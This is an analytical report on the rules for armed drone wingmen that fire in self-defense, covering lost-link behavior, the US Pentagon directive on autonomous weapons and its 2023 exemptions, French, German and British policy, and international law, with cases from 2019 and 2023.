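Ordinary military drones follow a standard procedure when they lose their link. A Reaper, for example, flies a route that its crew programmed beforehand, usually toward a safe area or home, until it regains contact. A wingman can plan its own route, so the harder problem is what it should do with its weapons.

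Under the American rule, a wingman that has no order to attack when jamming cuts the link is not allowed to fire, because nobody can authorize the shot. If it has already launched a missile, the missile continues, and the wingman can keep sending it updates on the target's position without the operator.

The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose a pilot orders a wingman to attack an enemy fighter that is still out of range. The wingman needs a minute to get close enough, but it loses the link after 20 seconds. A human has chosen the target, so firing would arguably follow the rule. But at 250 meters per second, the enemy fighter can travel 10 kilometers in the remaining 40 seconds. It may pass close to a friendly aircraft, and the wingman's radar may start tracking that aircraft instead. The pilot might also want to cancel the attack, but can't without the link.

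An expiry time on the pilot's permission would solve much of this problem. The permission could lapse, for example, 15 seconds after the last contact or as soon as the wingman loses track of the target, even briefly. A short limit makes a mistaken shot less likely, but it also gives the enemy more reason to jam the link, since cutting it would disarm the wingman. In its statements on the missile tests, the Air Force gives no such limit and says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That is more likely to hold on a test range than in a war with heavy jamming.

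Australia's arrangement is also vulnerable to jamming, because the MQ-28 received its permission by radio from another aircraft. Baykar hopes the Kızılelma will patrol a designated zone on its own, in which case it could keep fighting without a link. Looser rules will appeal to air forces that expect heavy jamming partly for this reason.

### Firing in self-defense

The official accounts of these tests contain no permission for a wingman to fire in self-defense without approval. The American rule, read literally, forbids it, because the rule covers "any weapon system" and makes no exception for a wingman under attack. The rule is also stricter than the Pentagon's general directive, which does not prohibit autonomous weapons. But it appears in a press release about one program, and the Air Force could write an exception without breaking any law.

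Flares and jammers are different because the rule concerns weapons, and few people would call a flare a weapon. A wingman with a missile warning sensor and a flare dispenser could therefore presumably release flares automatically, as an F/A-18 does. It could also turn away from the missile, since software already steers it.

The American, Australian and Turkish announcements describe radars, cameras and missiles on the wingmen, but no warning sensors, decoys or jammers for the drones' own protection. Air forces have good reason to keep such equipment secret, so the omission is weak evidence that the drones lack it. The infrared search and track sensor that the MQ-28 can carry is mainly for finding enemy aircraft at a distance, whereas a missile warning sensor has to watch every direction at once. Breaking Defense lists electronic attack among the missions planned for the American wingmen,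 but this chiefly means jamming enemy radars for the whole formation rather than protecting the drone itself.

The word "defensive" can also mislead. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* includes defensive missions among those planned for wingmen in the exercise. In air combat, a defensive mission usually means protecting an area or other aircraft, and a wingman flying one may well shoot first.

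The missile tests provide little evidence about whether human approval would be fast enough in self-defense, because a wingman has much more time when attacking an aircraft than when defending itself against a missile. Suppose a wingman and an enemy fighter are 60 kilometers apart and closing at 500 meters per second. A five-second wait for permission brings them 2.5 kilometers closer, about 4 percent of the distance. If the wingman instead detects a missile 10 kilometers away, approaching at 1,000 meters per second, the missile covers half the distance during the same wait.

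Distance to the operator adds little delay. Even through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, an order takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, so a request and its answer take about half a second. The operator needs most of the five seconds to notice the request, understand it and decide.

Larger groups of wingmen make this worse. Suppose there are three drones to each crewed aircraft, as in Conroy's ratio, all three detect a missile 10 kilometers away at the same moment, and one operator needs five seconds for each request. The operator answers the first wingman when the missile is still 5 kilometers away, the second just as the missile hits, and the third five seconds too late. The operator could save time by approving all three requests at once, but would then have checked almost nothing about any of them.

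The Strategist reports that American officials, including former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, have acknowledged that the West would find it harder to maintain human supervision if its enemies had fully autonomous combat aircraft. The American rule would most likely be relaxed first for self-defense, because a few seconds matter more there than in an attack on a distant fighter. The American wingmen are also too expensive to lose lightly. Breaking Defense reports that they cost roughly $28 million each, about a third as much as an F-35A.

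## Which national policies exempt automatic defense?

The United States exempts many automatic defensive weapons from the Pentagon's senior review, and since 2023 the exemptions have included weapons that defend uncrewed aircraft. France, Germany and Britain have published nothing as specific, but all three allow some automatic defense. France and Britain allow it because they accept limits set in advance as a form of human control, and Germany does so mostly through the weapons it buys.

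The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the further revision that the president ordered in June.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 policy normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

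The senior review requirement applies to any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if operators rarely use that mode. A semi-autonomous wingman needs no senior review, but if engineers added a mode in which it shot at incoming missiles by itself, the Air Force would need the approvals unless that mode fell under an exemption. The same would be true if the mode were added through a software update to an aircraft already in service.

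### How the exemptions grew

In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defended manned installations or the manned platforms carrying them. The weapon had to provide "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and it could not select humans as targets. The directive defines neither kind of attack, but a time-critical attack presumably leaves too little time for the usual decisions, while a saturation attack involves more missiles or aircraft than operators can handle one by one.

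This exemption clearly covered a Phalanx gun on a crewed warship, but not a wingman, because a wingman has nobody on board. A wingman that fired at missiles automatically would therefore have needed the senior review.

The 2023 version has four exemptions, in paragraph 1.2.d:

| Exempt use | Human role | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Operator selects the target | No autonomous mode |
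| Defense of installations and platforms with people in them | Operator can stop an engagement | Materiel targets; local defense; time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Operator can stop an engagement | Materiel targets |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | None specified | Materiel targets; compliance with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons |

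The exemption for crewed platforms now also covers networked defense, in which the weapon is located away from what it protects and receives data over a link. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, item (3) in the directive's list, is new.

Under the revised directive, a wingman that defends itself under supervision no longer needs the approval of top officials. That is more than a minor change for wingmen, although the revision as a whole was modest. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) similarly concluded that the update provided clarity rather than substantial changes.

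### The words missing from the new exemption

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles requires only that the weapon engage materiel targets "for defending" a deployed vehicle. It omits "local defense", "time-critical or saturation attacks", and the idea of intercepting an attack.

Read literally, the exemption for defending uncrewed aircraft covers much more than shooting down a missile. Suppose a slow enemy drone is 30 kilometers from a wingman and approaching at 50 meters per second. It needs ten minutes to arrive, which gives a pilot plenty of time to decide, so the attack is hardly time-critical. An automatic weapon used against the drone would probably not be exempt if it were defending a crewed aircraft, but it would be exempt when defending the wingman. A literal reading could also cover attacks on a radar that is tracking the wingman, or on a missile launcher that has not yet fired, since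 destroying either would help to defend the aircraft.

Lawyers often presume that drafters who put a condition in one clause and leave it out of the next did so on purpose. The directive's flow chart supports that presumption, because its question about crewed platforms mentions time-critical or saturation attacks and its question about uncrewed vehicles does not. The drafters may have wanted the uncrewed exemption to cover slower threats. In 2022, for instance, Iranian forces tried to tow away a small American sea drone, and an exemption limited to sudden attacks might not cover that. The Pentagon has not publicly explained the difference.

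The new exemption can also be read more narrowly, because "defending" implies that somebody is attacking or about to attack. On this reading, it extends the older exemption to uncrewed aircraft and boats but covers only the same kinds of attack. Otherwise, it would be odd that the Pentagon gave a machine more freedom to protect another machine than to protect a ship with 300 sailors on board. Horowitz's description of the changes as minor also fits the narrow reading better, because a general permission to attack anything that threatens a drone would be a major change.

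The wording supports the broad reading, although the purpose supports the narrow one. Under either reading, the exemption covers a wingman firing at a missile ten seconds away, but the choice of reading matters for any target that is slower and farther away.

### Does "materiel target" include an aircraft with a crew?

Both defensive exemptions are limited to materiel targets. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines materiel as all the items needed to equip, operate and support military activities. An older edition listed ships, tanks and aircraft by name. By that definition, a fighter is materiel whether or not someone is flying it.

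A practical argument also supports this reading. A warship's Aegis system, in its most automatic setting, may have to stop a crewed bomber on an attack run. An exemption for ship defense that excluded every crewed aircraft would not cover one of the main threats to ships.

The contrary argument is that "materiel" replaced the 2012 ban on selecting humans as targets, and that its purpose is still to keep machines from choosing whom to kill. A missile that destroys a crewed fighter may well kill the pilot, whatever the software has labeled as the target. However, the 2012 wording had the same weakness, because a weapon that selects an aircraft has not literally selected the person inside it.

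The literal reading probably better describes what the text allows. If "defending" is also read broadly, a supervised wingman could shoot down a crewed fighter 50 kilometers away because the fighter threatened it, and the weapon would have needed no senior review. Such a shot may not count as defense, but the exemption does not clearly exclude it.

None of this is a problem for a wingman that fires only at missiles, because missiles have no crew. The Pentagon could settle most of the uncertainty by replacing "materiel targets" with "munitions and uncrewed vehicles" in the exemption for wingmen.

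### Jamming without supervision

The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, so the exemption includes at least some jamming. The Pentagon requires that an operator be able to stop an exempt automatic gun or missile, but it does not require this for exempt jamming.

Flares are probably outside the directive altogether, since it covers only weapon systems.

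American policy therefore already distinguishes between automatic soft kill and automatic hard kill. A wingman that jams an incoming missile's seeker without anyone watching could avoid the senior review, but one that fires an interceptor at the missile could avoid it only if an operator is able to intervene. Anyone who cites automatic jamming as a precedent for automatic missiles has to either accept this extra condition or explain why it is unnecessary.

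The exemption could cover some lasers and not others. Military writers often call lasers non-kinetic because they fire no projectile, but the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons describes such weapons as intended to have reversible effects. A laser that dazzles a missile's seeker for a few seconds could meet that description, while one that burns through the missile's skin could not. The same turret might do both at different power settings, and the exemption would then depend on how the Air Force intends to use it.

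### What an exemption leaves in force

An exemption removes only the senior review. The service that wants the weapon must still conduct a legal review, test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, and certify that operators are trained. Commanders must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, which may forbid something that the directive exempts. Individual programs can also have stricter rules. For example, the Air Force currently allows only a human operator to decide to release a wingman's weapons.

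Commanders also may not use an exempt system for purposes the exemption does not cover. If the Air Force fields an automatic mode only for defending wingmen, a commander cannot use it to hunt enemy fighters without first getting the senior approval.

The senior review still has some value. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. The directive requires services to reduce unintended engagements in every autonomous weapon, but it states this check only for the senior review. The check matters for a wingman because its interceptor may fly past friendly aircraft on its way to the missile. The reviewers are also outside the service that wants to buy the weapon, whereas the service itself can decide that a weapon qualifies for an exemption. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require the service to record that decision,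 and a working group can advise on it, but only if the service asks.

Testing is a demanding check if a service takes it seriously. Suppose engineers want 95 percent confidence that a wingman's software mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 for a missile. The number of encounters they need, all without a single mistake, is roughly

n = 3 / p

where p is the highest error rate they will accept. That is 60,000 encounters, far more than anyone could fly. Most would have to be simulations, and the result would be only as good as the simulated radars, weather and aircraft. The directive asks for "acceptable" levels of risk and expressly does not ask for the lowest possible risk, so it gives no number that a wingman would have to meet.

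The remaining checks also need people to carry them out. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. In February 2026, the office responsible for overseeing such use had filled three of its ten positions, according to Congress's auditors, cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The shortage is a reason to doubt that every requirement gets equal attention, but it is not evidence that the legal reviews or weapons tests are weak, because that office does not conduct them.

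It is also unclear how much protection the senior review provided in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The Pentagon may have developed nothing that needed review, or the exemptions and the semi-autonomous category may have covered everything it developed. There is little public evidence about what has happened since. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons.

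Even when a system is not exempt, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole. The 2012 version of the directive expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but the services' duty to conduct legal reviews appears in a different part of the directive, and the waiver does not apply to it.

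### A wingman defending itself

In a hypothetical attack, a missile is ten seconds from an uncrewed wingman. The wingman's software identifies the missile and fires an interceptor without human approval, but an operator watching over a data link can switch the defense off.

The 2012 directive required the senior review for this weapon. The 2023 version exempts it if the wingman is "operationally deployed" and the supervision meets the definition, which requires that the operator be able to end engagements before they cause "unacceptable levels of damage".

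The definition doesn't necessarily require the operator to stop the first shot. An operator who notices a mistake after launch can't recall the interceptor unless it accepts an abort command, but can prevent the next launch. If a wingman carries four interceptors and fires two at each target, supervision could limit a mistake to one pair. But if that pair hits a friendly fighter, most people would already call the damage unacceptable. The definition is therefore easier to meet if the software checks carefully before the first shot, or if the interceptor can destroy itself in flight.

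### A wingman defending its crewed leader

The 2012 exemption for onboard defense did not cover a wingman firing at a missile headed for the crewed fighter, because the interceptor is not on board the aircraft it protects. The 2023 version allows networked defense of platforms with people on board, so the wingman can now qualify, but only for local defense against a time-critical or saturation attack.

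The attack is clearly time-critical if the wingman detects the missile 10 kilometers from the fighter, but arguably not if it detects the missile at 100 kilometers and the crew has 100 seconds to decide. "Local" is harder to apply because the directive gives no distance limit, though a wingman 2 kilometers from its leader presumably provides local defense.

The conditions for protecting the pilot are stricter than those for protecting the wingman. A service could avoid the stricter conditions by describing the weapon as a defense for wingmen. That description would often be hard to disprove, because when several aircraft fly close together, the software may not identify which one a missile is aimed at until the last few seconds. The simplest correction would be to apply the same conditions to both exemptions.

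### A wingman that has lost its link

If an uncrewed platform's communications failed, the 2012 directive barred its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule.

The deletion changes little for a purely semi-autonomous wingman, because such a weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. It matters more for designers, who are no longer specifically required to plan for link failure.

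The category of a wingman with an automatic defensive mode depends on its design, so losing the link does not by itself change the category. But the design must let the operator intervene even during "a weapon system failure", including one caused by jamming. If designers intend the wingman to keep firing after losing the link, they have deliberately removed the operator's ability to stop it during a failure that any competent enemy will try to cause.

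On the better reading, this design is not operator-supervised and needs the senior review. A wingman that holds fire once it loses contact would still be exempt. One that keeps defending itself for a few seconds after the last contact would arguably be exempt too, if the time limit and the number of shots were small enough to keep the possible damage acceptable.

| Wingman's action | 2012 version | 2023 version |
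|---|---|---|
| Fires at a missile its pilot selected, with no autonomous mode | Exempt | Exempt |
| Defends itself under supervision | Senior review | Exempt |
| Defends its crewed leader under supervision | Senior review | Exempt if the defense is local and the attack time-critical or saturating |
| Keeps firing indefinitely after losing its link | Senior review | Probably senior review |
| Jams a missile's seeker | Exempt | Exempt |

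The exemption is least useful when a wingman may most need automatic defense, because an enemy that fires a missile will often also jam the link. A wingman designed to stay within the exemption would then have to stop firing within seconds. The Air Force could still ask for senior approval of a wingman that keeps firing without supervision.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. In practice, the memorandum shortens the interval from ten years to one.

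No revision appears to have been published three months after the deadline, so the latest public text still contains the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon has kept, widened or narrowed it in a draft. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new policy may never become public.

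The memorandum gives reasons to expect change in both directions. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who want wingmen quickly could easily count the senior review as one. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is close to the operator supervision in the present exemption.

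The Pentagon could change the exemption without editing it, because the exemption relies on terms defined elsewhere. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. Under that approach, a fighter that detects a missile, software that assigns the response and a wingman that fires would probably count as one system. Officials would then have to judge how the whole group is supervised instead of judging one aircraft at a time. This would suit networked defense, where the mistake may come from a different aircraft than the one that fires.

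Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona challenged the plan within weeks. In a letter requesting answers by 26 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger one by manipulating a system fielded in haste.

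Automatic defense is particularly vulnerable to that kind of manipulation because it responds to what the enemy does. An enemy who learned which signals a wingman treats as a missile could imitate them near an allied airliner or fighter, causing the wingman to fire toward that aircraft. The new exemption has no specific safeguard against this, though the general testing rules require tests against realistic enemy countermeasures.

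Congress has also started drafting its own rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force.

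Such a provision might not affect a wingman that shoots only at missiles. Destroying a missile kills nobody unless something goes wrong, so it is arguably not a lethal use of force. The law would also change little for wingmen if a commander could exercise this authority by switching on an automatic defense before takeoff. But the Pentagon could not rewrite the law by itself, as it can the directive.

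### France

France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it distinguishes from partially autonomous ones. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control.

France's defense ethics committee, a panel of civilians and officers that advises the minister, distinguished fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones in an April 2021 opinion. It described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, and can act without human commanders assessing the situation. The committee recommended that France renounce such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon can carry out tasks such as identification, interception and engagement, but only after commanders have assessed the situation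 and set conditions, including limits on time and space.

A wingman that shoots down missiles fits the second description fairly well. A commander could allow it to intercept anything that approaches the formation at more than 600 meters per second, inside a marked area, for the next hour. The wingman would choose which missile to shoot, but it couldn't extend the time limit or lower the speed threshold.

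France thus allows automatic defense without specifically exempting it. It distinguishes weapons by who sets their rules, not by whether they defend or attack, so the same reasoning could cover a wingman that attacks radars within set limits. The French refusal also excludes less than it appears to, because a weapon can select its own targets without rewriting its orders, and few commanders would want one that rewrites them.

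### Germany

German governments have used stricter language. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control, and the 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely" beyond human control. The word "completely" narrows the rejection, since a weapon with an off switch and a time limit is still partly under human control.

The German position on FCAS, the planned fighter and its drones, is that a human must retain control over the use of weapons. In 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel to consider how designers could build such control into the aircraft. Neither the position nor the panel's work is a published rule for a drone under attack. Under a strict reading of human control, a pilot would have to approve each interceptor, which may be impossible when the warning comes late, but a looser reading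 would only require the pilot to switch the defense on and off.

Germany's purchases suggest the looser reading, at least for defense. In 2021 it ordered the Trophy system for some of its Leopard 2 tanks. Trophy fires without waiting for the crew, so the German army evidently accepts automatic hard kill against munitions. The purchase is weaker evidence that Germany would accept it from a wingman whose interceptor can fly several kilometers, because Trophy's fragments travel only a short distance and a tank crew is present to switch it off.

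### Britain

Of the three national policies, Britain's most explicitly allows for automatic defense. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it by setting its operating limits beforehand.

To illustrate the need for flexibility, the ministry argued that a weapon protecting a Royal Navy ship from hypersonic missiles may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person can react. A wingman with ten seconds' warning has a similar problem, so the policy could plausibly cover it. But the ship has a crew to protect, and a ministry official might reasonably demand more human involvement when only a drone is at risk.

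Nobody can test a weapon against the term "context-appropriate" without knowing how the ministry judges the context. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. Britain has therefore avoided the American problem of missing words in an exemption, but outsiders have no text they can use to work out whether a particular wingman would qualify.

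The main difference from American policy is that in Britain and probably in France, limits that a commander set before takeoff can count as human control even when the link to the wingman is lost. The American exemption applies only if an operator can intervene while the wingman is defending itself.

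## What does international law say about a drone that fires to defend itself?

International law has no special rule for a drone that fires to defend itself. In peacetime, the shot is lawful only if the drone's state can justify it as self-defense. In an armed conflict, the shot is subject to the same rules as any other attack. An exemption in national policy does not change these legal requirements. The nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, the law of war and human rights law all apply to autonomous weapons.

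### Self-defense by a state, a unit and a person

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". This right is an exception to the Charter's general ban on force between states, and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so a minor border clash might not qualify. In 2003 the court left open whether mining a single warship could be enough. The United States, by contrast, holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense.

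A ship's captain under fire usually relies on unit self-defense instead. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* describes this as a commander's right to defend the unit, and other units from the same country, against an attack or an imminent attack. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law published the handbook in 2009 to help militaries draft their own rules. Some countries also make unit self-defense a duty.

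Individual self-defense is a person's right to use force against an attacker. Its limits come mostly from national criminal law.

| Right | Who holds it | Could it cover an uncrewed wingman? |
|---|---|---|
| National self-defense | The state | Yes, if the attack on the aircraft is an armed attack |
| Unit self-defense | The commander | Probably, if the wingman counts as part of the unit |
| Individual self-defense | A person | Only if the attack also endangers somebody |

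Lawyers disagree about the legal basis for unit self-defense. Some treat it as Article 51 of the UN Charter applied on a small scale, so an attack on a single aircraft must be grave enough to count as an armed attack. Others treat it as a separate right based on long military practice, which would let a commander respond immediately to a lesser use of force. The difference matters for a wingman because the loss of one uncrewed aircraft is near the bottom of any scale of gravity.

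### Whose right would a wingman exercise?

One view is that a wingman is state property. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes an attack on another state's "air fleets", without mentioning crews. But states have often accepted the loss of a drone without using force. When a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, the United States called it sovereign property, demanded its return and got it back five days later. Many countries also restrict deadly force in defense of property alone. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is somewhat more permissive, since it allows a person accused of a war crime to argue that they were protecting property "essential for accomplishing a military mission". A wingman on a combat mission might qualify, though the United States and Turkey have not joined the court.

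A second view is that the wingman is part of a unit. A commander's right to defend a ship covers its radar and helicopter as well as its sailors, and the captain isn't expected to check whether a missile is heading for an empty compartment before firing at it. An American version of the rules from 2000 described unit self-defense as defending a "force element", which could easily be an uncrewed aircraft. This argument works best when the wingman flies close to its leader, because whoever shoots at one may shoot at the other next, and less well when the wingman flies alone 100 kilometers ahead.

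The third view is that the wingman has no right of self-defense of its own, whatever category it belongs to. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Rights presumably work the same way. This view is correct, but it doesn't by itself rule out using a wingman that defends itself, since a captain may use a Phalanx gun, which has no right of self-defense either.

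The best reading combines the last two views. The commander holds the right of self-defense, which covers the wingman, and may exercise it with the wingman's interceptor. The timing remains awkward because unit self-defense assumes that a commander judges a threat as it appears, but a commander who switched on an automatic defense before takeoff judged only a kind of threat.

In December 2002, a US Predator drone over Iraq fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter that was attacking it. The Stinger missed and the MiG shot the Predator down. The case is of little use for judging an automatic shot in peacetime, because a crew on the ground was controlling the Predator and it was flying in a no-fly zone that the United States was already using force to maintain.

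### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement usually allow self-defense in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement, which are partly public, define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it designates. The definition also covers force used directly to impede the mission of US forces. They define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force, where imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

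A missile flying toward a wingman is about as clear a hostile act as there is. A sensor can measure the missile's course and speed, so nobody has to guess the intent of the people who made or launched it.

Hostile intent is much harder for software to recognize. The Sanremo Handbook gives examples of conduct that may show it, including aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, and illuminating a target with radar. Japan said that a Chinese frigate locked its fire-control radar on a Japanese destroyer in the East China Sea in January 2013, but the destroyer did not fire and no attack followed. A machine that treated radar lock as sufficient proof of hostile intent would have fired and could have started a battle. People also consider context, such as how the other ship behaved last week and whether the two governments are in a crisis, but a wingman's sensors can detect little of that.

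The force also has to be necessary and proportionate. The classic statement of necessity comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A missile ten seconds away fits this description unusually well. Under the American rules, necessity lasts only as long as the other side continues its hostile act or hostile intent.

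Proportionality in self-defense limits force to what is needed to end the threat. The American rules allow a response stronger than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope go no further than required. An interceptor is close to ideal by this standard because it destroys the missile without attacking the people who fired it. If the interceptor endangers bystanders and flares would have worked, there is some case that using it was unnecessary. Otherwise, a defender doesn't have to risk the aircraft by relying on flares.

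### Iran and the RQ-4, 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz with a surface-to-air missile. The drone was unarmed and cost more than $100 million. The United States said the drone had been in international airspace, 34 kilometers from the Iranian coast. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace and ignored radio warnings, and it invoked Article 51 in a letter to the Security Council.

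If the American account is right, Iran's missile was an unlawful use of force, and destroying it with an interceptor carried by the drone would have been a clear case of self-defense.

The answer is less certain if the drone was in Iranian airspace, as Iran claimed. Foreign military aircraft may not enter a country's airspace without permission, and nobody can claim self-defense against lawful force. Even then, Iran's shot may have been unlawful, because one unarmed drone is hardly an armed attack, and states are supposed to warn or escort an intruder before shooting. But much of the objection to shooting at intruding aircraft comes from the danger to the people on board, so Iran's case is stronger than it would have been against a crewed aircraft, and the legal case for the drone shooting back is weaker.

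National airspace normally extends 12 nautical miles, or 22 kilometers, from the coast. By the American figures, the drone was about 12 kilometers outside it, which an RQ-4 covers in a little over a minute. Software can compare a satellite position with a line on a map but cannot determine whose map is right, so a commander would have to decide in advance whether to leave the interceptor switched on near a disputed border.

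Destroying the missile battery once its missile was in the air would not have saved the drone. The United States could have justified doing so only if a second launch seemed imminent or as part of a wider response under Article 51. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then called them off. He said a general had estimated 150 deaths, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". His explanation was more political than legal, but the absence of a crew clearly affected how much force seemed acceptable. A commander of the Revolutionary Guards likewise said that Iran had spared a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby. A drone programmed to fire back at the battery would have killed Iranians before either government could show restraint.

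### The collision over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the US military, they dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it for more than half an hour, until one of them struck its propeller. The operators then brought the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone lost control in a sharp maneuver. American video shows a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches and, after a later pass, a damaged propeller blade. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the aggressive flying was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was.

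An interceptor built to hit missiles would not have helped here, because the only possible target was a fighter with a pilot in it.

The American definition of a hostile act arguably covers the fuel dumping, since it was meant to interfere with the drone's mission, but that does not make killing the pilot necessary. The drone's operators had half an hour to turn away or complain by radio, and they could expect to lose an aircraft with nobody on board. After the collision, the fighter was no longer attacking, so a shot would have looked like revenge. The case for firing is strongest in the last few seconds before impact, when nobody could tell whether the pilot meant to ram the drone or just frighten its operators. At one kilometer, a course that hits the drone differs by about half a degree from one that misses by 10 meters, and the pilot can still change course.

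A drone with a simple rule, such as firing at anything on a collision course, might therefore have shot down a Russian fighter performing a stunt. Electronic jamming or an evasive turn would have been much easier to justify legally, although neither would have been very effective against a fighter several times as fast.

Even flares would have been risky, because a drone that released them into a fighter's path could itself be accused of a hostile act. According to the US Air Force, a Russian fighter over Syria released flares above another MQ-9 in July 2023, and one flare badly damaged the drone's propeller.

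### Defense under the law of war

The rules change once an armed conflict exists. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A soldier repelling an assault is therefore also attacking in the legal sense, and must take the same care to protect civilians as the soldier who launched the assault. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, but the United States accepts the basic duties of distinction and proportionality as binding on all states.

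Calling a shot defensive does not add much legal permission either. In a war between states, an enemy fighter aircraft is a lawful target whether or not it is threatening anybody, so a wingman does not need to wait for a hostile act before firing. Its commanders may still choose to require one in their rules of engagement.

Three duties apply to the shot:

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and combatants. A wingman may not fire at an airliner that it has good reason to recognize as one.
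- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is a different test from proportionality in self-defense, which compares the response with the threat.
- Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means that reduce civilian harm.

Verification is the hardest of these for an automatic defense to satisfy. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object the weapon selects, so nobody can complete it when they switch the weapon on. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual object to be targeted.

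If a wingman fires only at missiles, a commander can settle the legal status of its targets in advance, because every hostile missile in flight is a military objective. The other parts of the legal assessment depend on what happens in the air. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a hostile missile. That was a failure of reliability, because such a missile would have been a lawful target. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, which leaves some room when there are only ten seconds to act. But the time pressure makes some earlier precautions more important, such as adding a second sensor or closing a block of airspace to friendly aircraft.

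### Is destroying a missile an attack?

On an ordinary reading of Article 49(1), shooting down an incoming missile is an attack, because the missile belongs to the adversary and destroying it is an act of violence. The opposing argument is that the rules on attacks exist to protect people and civilian objects from being struck. A missile in flight has no civilian use and nobody inside, so on this view destroying it is closer to blocking an attack than to making one.

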